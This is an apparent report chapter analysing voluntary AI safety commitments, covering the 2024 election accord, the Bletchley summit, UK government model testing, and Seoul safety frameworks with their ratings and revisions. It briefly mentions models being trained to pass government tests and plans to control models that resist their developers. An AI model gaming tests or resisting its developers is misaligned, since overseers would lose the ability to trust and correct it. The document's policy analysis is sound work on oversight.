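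| September 2024 | An update on the accord's own website | Fewer than half |
| December 2024 | A request from the Brennan Center | 12 of 27 |

Six companies reported every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. On average, the submitted reports covered 66% of the eight commitments. The replies to Warner covered only 75%, although companies could write whatever they liked. Warner's letter got the best response, probably because companies have more to lose by ignoring a senator than by ignoring a think tank.

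The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates whether a company's report showed that it had met, partly met, or not met each commitment. The researchers assumed that everything the companies wrote was true. They excused a company from commitments that did not apply to it, so Arm, which designs processors, did not need a policy on deceptive posts. They kept each company's best rating from the three occasions.

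Even under these generous rules, every company had only partly met a substantial share of its promises. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but did not explain what they did about such attempts. Google's promise to educate the public received the top rating based on its letter to Warner, which described election information panels and €25 million in spending, but only the middle rating based on a sentence on the accord's website about supporting media literacy. Google's conduct was presumably the same in both cases, so the ratings measured the quality of the reports more than the work behind them.

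As in the White House study, a commitment was rated "not met" if the company didn't report on it. Companies that had sent no report on that occasion received 65.5% of the "not met" ratings, and the rest went to companies whose reports skipped a commitment. The method is easier to defend here than in the White House study, because openness with the public was one of the eight promises. A signatory that ignored all three opportunities to report had probably broken that promise, whatever it did about deepfakes.

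Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which answered every request about elections, were also among the top four companies in the study of the White House pledges. They may be better at keeping promises, or they may just have more staff to write about those promises. Both studies relied on what companies chose to disclose, so their results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. It is hard to give the accord much credit for this without some idea of what would have happened otherwise. The companies' precautions might have worked, or the danger might have been smaller that year than people feared. The Brennan Center expects the threat to grow and warns against taking comfort from one year.

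Its main proposal was that signatories to any future accord should pay into a common fund for independent audits, with experts from universities and civil society supervising the auditors. This would avoid the main weakness of the Pymetrics audit because no single company could choose a friendly auditor, though companies would still provide the money and could stop paying. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, also criticized the accord for lacking concrete benchmarks and hoped that companies would replace it with something more lasting when it expired. In February 2025, after the elections the accord was meant to protect, the Munich conference brought together 25 people from companies, governments, universities and civil society to discuss it.

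## The Bletchley Park summit and the dispute over industry influence

In 2023 the White House asked companies to promise to test their models, while the British government wanted to do some of the testing itself. The British effort began in May, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them by turning to the risks of AI, invited them to a summit in November, and got each to agree to let British officials test new models before release. The three companies had therefore agreed to the summit's most important promise in a private meeting months before it opened.

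### Who came, and what they discussed

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government chose both the guests and the subject. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, an investor who helped plan the event, had announced the limit because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later gave the official count as about 150.

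The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 entries besides the host:

| Type | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Oxford, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Future of Life Institute |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Tencent, the Frontier Model Forum |
| Governments | 27 | United States, China, India, Kenya, Brazil |
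| International organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, European Commission |

Industry made up a third of the list, with 40 organisations, and UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of them were headquartered in the United States. The categories are loose. Cohere for AI, the research arm of a developer, counts as civil society, while Apollo Research, which tests other companies' models for dangerous behaviour, counts as industry. No trade union appears on the list.

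On the second day, which was more selective, leaders from ten countries, the European Union and nine companies agreed on government testing. China's vice minister of science and technology had signed the summit's declaration the day before, but Rappler reported that China was absent from the testing session and did not join the agreement. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) counted three civil society representatives at the summit table.

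The roundtables were held in private. The public record of the first day's discussions is a set of short summaries, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which officials had reviewed with the chairs. The first roundtable covered the misuse of frontier AI to threaten global safety, consistent with the government's decision to focus on the most capable models.

That decision also shaped *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the first day. The declaration first discusses AI in housing, jobs, health and justice, and lists bias, privacy and fairness among the issues that need to be addressed, calling all of them "critically important". It then turns to frontier models and their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It gives developers of such models a "particularly strong responsibility"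 for safety, but merely encourages them to be open about their plans. Its agenda for future work covers only frontier risk. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration's promise to meet again led to further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

### The other products

A few days before the summit, leading developers published their safety policies at the government's request. These were early versions of the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul the following May.

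The countries also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who had attended the 2017 Asilomar conference. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) describes the report's purpose as assessing existing research and setting priorities for more. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. No company can veto the report's conclusions, but the scientists can review only the evidence available to them, and developers keep much of what they know about their best models private.

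The summit's largest product was a new kind of public body. Sunak launched the UK AI Safety Institute there, and the United States set up its own at about the same time. By May 2026 the British institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. The American body has survived a change of president. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that let it test models before release, and it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

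In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025) reported the change in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, along with a deal for Anthropic to help transform public services. A government can properly buy from a company whose models it tests, but doing so gives it another reason to stay on good terms with that company.

### The promise of access

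Sunak called the understanding on testing a "historic agreement", but the text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. The leaders "recognised the importance" of working together to test models before and after release. Developers accepted a responsibility to test their own models, and governments acknowledged a growing role in making sure that outsiders test them too. No company promised to hand over a model, and the text includes no deadline or description of what testers may examine.

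The text also gave the main role to the governments of the countries where the models were developed, a clause that mattered a good deal three years later. Most of the leading models came from the United States. Other governments remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, but the text gave them no right to test an American model.

Britain was therefore relying on the earlier Downing Street promise of "early or priority access", which Sunak had announced in June 2023. According to TIME, officials and the companies had agreed on this wording before anyone worked out what it meant. The government first asked for the model weights, which would have let its researchers examine the inside of a model. The companies refused, partly because other governments might then demand the weights too. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

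The two sides settled on testing through a chat interface, with the models still on the companies' computers. A company that could watch the tests might train its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type in classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert help with the first can probably give it with the second.

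By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If those three were the only ones, it tested the other 13 after release. Testing after release can still lead to better safeguards, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

Google DeepMind then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the institute access first. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a group of politicians asked the company to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Otherwise, a company could avoid a promise to test before deployment by calling a public release an experiment.

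The arrangement worked best in April 2026, when Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the findings as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

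Five months later the access was in doubt. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a report in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed a decision to block British testing of advanced American models. If that report is right, the US government was at least partly responsible for the refusals in September. The institute had always relied on the companies' goodwill, which was a weak basis for its work, and the dispute showed that it also depended on the US government.

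The institute still has no power to compel anyone, so it can audit a company only with that company's permission. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but in November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still relied on developers' goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow louder. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

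### The charge of capture

On 30 October 2023, before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Its main complaint, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), was that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". Ekklesia listed among the union signatories the American AFL-CIO and the European and international trade union confederations, which together represent tens of millions of workers.

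The absence of unions is hard to defend. AI was already affecting hiring and the monitoring of staff, and a government that invited 40 industry bodies could also have invited the TUC. The signatories also complained, in a part of the letter quoted by the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*, that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". This is fair about the second day but less so about the whole guest list, which included the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, all of which work on the harms that the signatories cared about.

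The signatories also objected that the summit concentrated on speculative dangers at the expense of harms people were already suffering, such as biased decisions about jobs or benefits. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* had made a similar complaint that June, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee later took a milder position. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers, but did not rule out a catastrophe.

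A focus on distant risks might suit the companies for two reasons. A rule about hypothetical future models costs them little today, while a rule about biased hiring software or the use of copyrighted text would affect products they already sell. Strict safety rules can also protect large companies from small ones. If mandatory tests cost £5 million per model, they would add 0.5% to the cost of a £1 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a £10 million one. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of the three civil society representatives Axios counted, praised the commitment to test models before release but warned that the summit might further entrench the dominance of a few private companies.

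### The reply

Sunak answered that until then only the companies had been testing new models, and that nobody should rely on them to "mark their own homework". The summit changed this. The institute hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and since then it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute's staff had taken about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute gives its results to the model's developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

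Hiring from the industry carries some risk of capture, because recruits may share their former employers' assumptions. But few other people know how to test these models, and many of the recruits gave up far higher pay. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares after joining, before the company's value rose more than two-hundredfold.

The reply is weaker on what happens after a test. The institute often keeps its results private and does not disclose whether a company acted on them. It receives no information about how developers train their models. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of testing is not good enough to rule out every danger, so the institute can find problems but cannot certify that a model is safe. Irving also admitted that in a purely voluntary system it is hard not to worry about relations with the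 companies. Critics who warn of industry capture would predict this, but one would also expect it of an honest tester with no legal powers.

Later events have strengthened the defenders' case for the choice of subject. By May 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. Serious AI hacking is no longer speculative, and governments that had built a testing institute were better prepared for it. This doesn't vindicate the predictions of human extinction that many critics had in mind.

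### What 17 experts thought companies were doing

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), is a careful study of how developers influence policy. Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, soon after Bletchley. Thirteen were with people in American government, research or civil society, three with people at European organisations and one with a British policy expert. None of the interviewees worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed each of them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

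| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Steering officials toward some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers, or controlling the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models while publicising flattering examples |

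One interviewee described developers holding workshops where they framed for policymakers the question of which AI harms were most important. Another argued that attention to chatbots and image generators let military and police uses of AI go unnoticed. Some experts also worried that companies' own promises, such as the voluntary commitments at the White House, were becoming the template for regulation.

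These examples support part of the critics' case, but most of them do not involve distant risks. The experts interviewed mentioned claims that regulation would mean losing a race with China or damaging the economy. One complained that companies treated demographic diversity in generated images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics, so that one present-day harm drew attention away from others. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would make regulation too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of these thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

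A later study of news coverage had similar findings. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a search for 27 patterns of corporate capture in articles published around large international AI events. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation. Companies that want weak rules apparently find this argument more useful than warnings about catastrophe.

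Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it has produced a policy that harms the public. Their interviews can't establish that this has happened, because they recorded only what informed people believed about the influence. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list of channels of influence probably led them to name more. The study also deliberately excluded cases in which industry influence helps the public, so it can't help readers weigh Bletchley's benefits against its drawbacks.

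### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint about distraction. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

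Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and how likely and serious those outcomes would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance, corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
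|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

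The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not reappear in the larger third study. A rough calculation from the third study's published figures puts the true change between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. In every group of that study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

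This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the critics of Bletchley were mainly worried about governments. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, while a minister with two days of meetings and a fixed budget has to choose. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

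To test that, researchers could compare the money, staff and parliamentary time that governments gave to each kind of harm before and after the summit. The limited evidence is mixed. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes rules on discrimination and surveillance, a few months after Bletchley, so talk of catastrophe did not stop that work. When the British government renamed its institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss for people who cared about present harms, but the new priorities were crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and the government also dropped the word "safety" from the name.

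## The Seoul commitments: safety frameworks promised, published and rated

The leaders at Bletchley Park agreed that powerful models needed testing, but they did not settle what a developer should do if a test found something dangerous. At the next summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Among other things, the companies promised to stop work on a model if they could not make it safe enough.

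### What the companies promised

Ten of the sixteen were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. By 7 February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also listed Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and Minimax from China.

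The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. Each company promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below the thresholds. The White House pledges of 2023 contained no such promise. The Seoul text also repeated most of those earlier pledges, such as red-teaming and guarding model weights, as current best practice.

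Companies kept a good deal of freedom. Each chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and could withhold sensitive commercial information from the public. Its approach could also "evolve" as long as it published its reasons, a condition that became important when companies started rewriting their frameworks. The commitments covered only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company well behind the leaders could argue that it had nothing to assess, although it had still promised to publish a framework.

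For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would make such commitments mandatory. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

### How a framework works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets out the wording of twelve of them. OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, has a fairly clear structure. It handles biological and chemical weapons like this:

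| Part | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human help |
| Test | Staff try to draw out everything the model can do, then write a report on its capabilities |
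| Safeguard | A High model needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it |
| Decision | A group of staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision |

In July 2025 OpenAI applied this rule to ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definite evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule that out, so it treated the model as High. It released the model with extra safeguards, including automatic monitoring of conversations about biology.

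The word "meaningful" in OpenAI's threshold is hard to apply. The most direct test is an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model and others without it. Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete the key steps with the tools of 2021, and 12 in 100 can with the model. OpenAI's threshold includes no figure for deciding whether the extra seven are meaningful. The Seoul text states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and a threshold like this only partly meets that condition. Companies have some excuse, because nobody knows what increase in ability would lead to an actual attack.

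### Who published one

The deadline prompted most companies to publish a framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks that September. Several others, including Meta and Microsoft, published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. By March 2025 METR (2025) had found twelve, although xAI's was still a draft. In it, xAI promised a final version within three months, but it did not publish one until August.

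After the deadline had passed, progress stopped. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve companies in December 2025:

| Status | First sixteen signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

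IBM had only summarised its existing AI rules, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework. Inflection has the best excuse for falling short, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test and found in February 2025 that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral, xAI and Meta, even though Meta had published on time. Publication alone was not enough because, under the Seoul text, a framework should also include thresholds and a promise to halt both development and deployment if safeguards fail. In METR's survey, only six of the twelve frameworks had all of these in December 2025, and Cohere's had none. Cohere's framework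 covered problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs, but Cohere left out nuclear weapons and self-copying AI because it considered the research on them too immature. The result is not a framework for severe risks, though the approach may be sensible for a company that sells modest models to businesses.

### How good the documents are

When the companies signed, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed the promise but complained that people "pay almost no attention" to what such policies contain or whether companies follow them. Stelling, Murray and four colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, made the most detailed attempt to examine the policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

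They judged the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 10% for a bare mention, and up to 100% for a full and detailed commitment. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups for every company, a second scored the fourth, and two others reviewed all the scores. Set beside METR's survey, the scores look like this:

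| Company | Score | Sets thresholds | Would halt deployment | Would halt development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
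| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

The six companies with all three elements also have the six highest scores, so the two checks broadly agree. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It is more useful to compare the scores with what companies have already managed. A company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Nobody knows whether a single company could carry out all these practices at once, but at least one company has already put each of them in writing.

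None of the twelve frameworks scored above 10% on searching for unknown kinds of risk, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Plans to keep control of a model that resists its developers had a median score of 6% and mostly described research the company hoped to do. Seven frameworks did not mention internal audits, and no company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

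The gap in responsibility is the hardest to excuse because banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades, while nobody has invented a reliable way to control a dangerous AI system. Only Anthropic clearly described an executive in charge of its framework. OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta, and the study's criteria come from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the six researchers. Both facts call for some caution, but the researchers disclose them and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the scoring. A larger limitation is that the researchers scored only what companies wrote, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework.

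The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than the companies' safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
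| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba received the same grade for safety frameworks, although Z.ai had broken a promise to publish one and Alibaba had never made such a promise. The reviewers gave both some credit for having safety teams. They also found that no company had run uplift trials, the most direct test of the thresholds for weapons, on the models in the index.

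Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the Institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Their standards for a passing grade are probably high, but this doesn't explain why they ranked one company above another. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can add their own safeguards and outsiders can examine the models. The argument has some merit for grades about safeguards, but it doesn't justify having no framework, since Meta published both a framework and its models' weights. It also doesn't address the risk that a customer will remove the safeguards.

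### Whether companies followed them

Frameworks have changed what some companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required this because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons. About a week earlier, though, Anthropic had made the requirement easier to meet by revising the policy so that the protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

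xAI did worse. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although its draft framework included a commitment to share such results. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model also exceeded the thresholds for hacking in that draft. The final version, a month later, no longer contained them.

The best-known dispute concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released it as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, and within a week anyone could use it for free. Google published a short model card, which describes a model and its tests, in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* reported that Google disclosed in this documentation that the model's skill at cyberattacks had "passed our early warning alert threshold". This threshold comes before the critical level. Google judged that the model had not reached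 the critical level, so its framework did not forbid the release. But the public had been using the model for about a month without knowing how close it had come to that level.

In late August, sixty British politicians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their open letter to Hassabis, which the campaign group PauseAI UK organised, called the release a dangerous precedent. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online. They wanted Google to define deployment clearly, commit to a timetable for its safety reports, and disclose which governments and outside groups had tested each model, and when.

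Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. The model did go through outside checks, but the institute had not received it before its release, which was the point of the complaint.

Google has a reasonable defence under the wording of the Seoul commitments. They require companies to assess a model before deployment, to consider outside tests "as appropriate", and to be open with the public, but they give no date for any report. The politicians had a stronger case about the purpose of the commitments, because a safety report can't help people decide whether to use a model if it arrives a month after they have started. The companies that had met a fixed deadline for their frameworks had none for reports on individual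 models, and Google's report was late.

### Rewriting the promises

Frameworks need revision because AI changes quickly, and the Seoul text allowed it if companies explained the changes. Stelling and colleagues compared versions from two companies and found changes that weakened commitments without clear justification. xAI's final version replaced a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" share information with them. Google DeepMind had earlier set one threshold at AI that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0, from September 2025, changed this to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which is too vague to measure a model against. The same version also added a provision that lets Google consider competitors' behaviour when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

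By mid-2026, the five companies in the index that had frameworks had all updated and expanded them. Google's framework now also covers manipulation, AI that works against its developers' wishes, and models that only its own staff use. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its original promise had been the clearest. In 2023 it had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3 of its policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors are doing. METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.1 by June.

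Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the one that had stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone. Anthropic had also hoped that tests would show clearly when a model crossed a threshold and that governments would respond, but the results were often ambiguous and governments did little. Some of the strongest protections, such as security against a hostile state, were probably beyond any single company. In place of the old promise, the new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular public risk reports, some of which will be reviewed by outsiders.

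The argument about competitors is serious. In the earlier model of promises, *g* is what a company gains by breaking one. For a promise to pause during a race, *g* could be most of the company's business, and no realistic loss of reputation would outweigh it. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep isn't worth much, and withdrawing it in advance is more honest than breaking it later.

But a conditional promise may be worth even less. If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, both can keep their word without pausing. Such promises can stop a race only if something else, such as a treaty or a law, gets both companies to stop at once. Anthropic's old promise was unusual because it would have applied whatever its rivals did. One of the Institute's reviewers probably overstated the effect of the retreat in judging that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board",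 since Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and xAI's cuts came first, and Anthropic's own previous policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked them.

The revision is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul. The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot contain has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic can reply that the text lets a company's approach evolve if the company publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did far more fully than xAI or Google DeepMind. If that reply is right, a signatory can abandon any of the commitments, including the one that made them stronger than the White House pledges, as long as it publishes its reasons.

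### From pledge to law

The Seoul commitment to have a safety framework is now much harder to abandon, because laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest developers to have one (METR, 2026). California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The EU's AI Act sets general duties for powerful models, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how a company can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused.

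| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Twenty companies that chose to sign | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Companies that sign. Others with models above 10²⁵ calculations must show in another way that they obey the Act |
| Publication | By the Paris summit | On the company's website | To the EU's AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary |
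| Thresholds | The company chooses | The company chooses | The company chooses, but they must be measurable |
| If it cannot contain a risk | Do not develop or deploy | Do what the company's own framework requires | Do not proceed |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act, which regulators have been able to impose since August 2026 |

California's law strengthened the clause on publication by requiring companies to follow what they publish. They must also report their risk assessments by the day they release a model, so a delay like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro could now lead to a fine. The clause became weaker in European law. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has never seen.

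California's SB 53 holds companies only to what they have written in their frameworks, so it cannot enforce the promise to halt against a company that has removed its commitment to pause. This gives lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer frameworks. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its voluntary policy.

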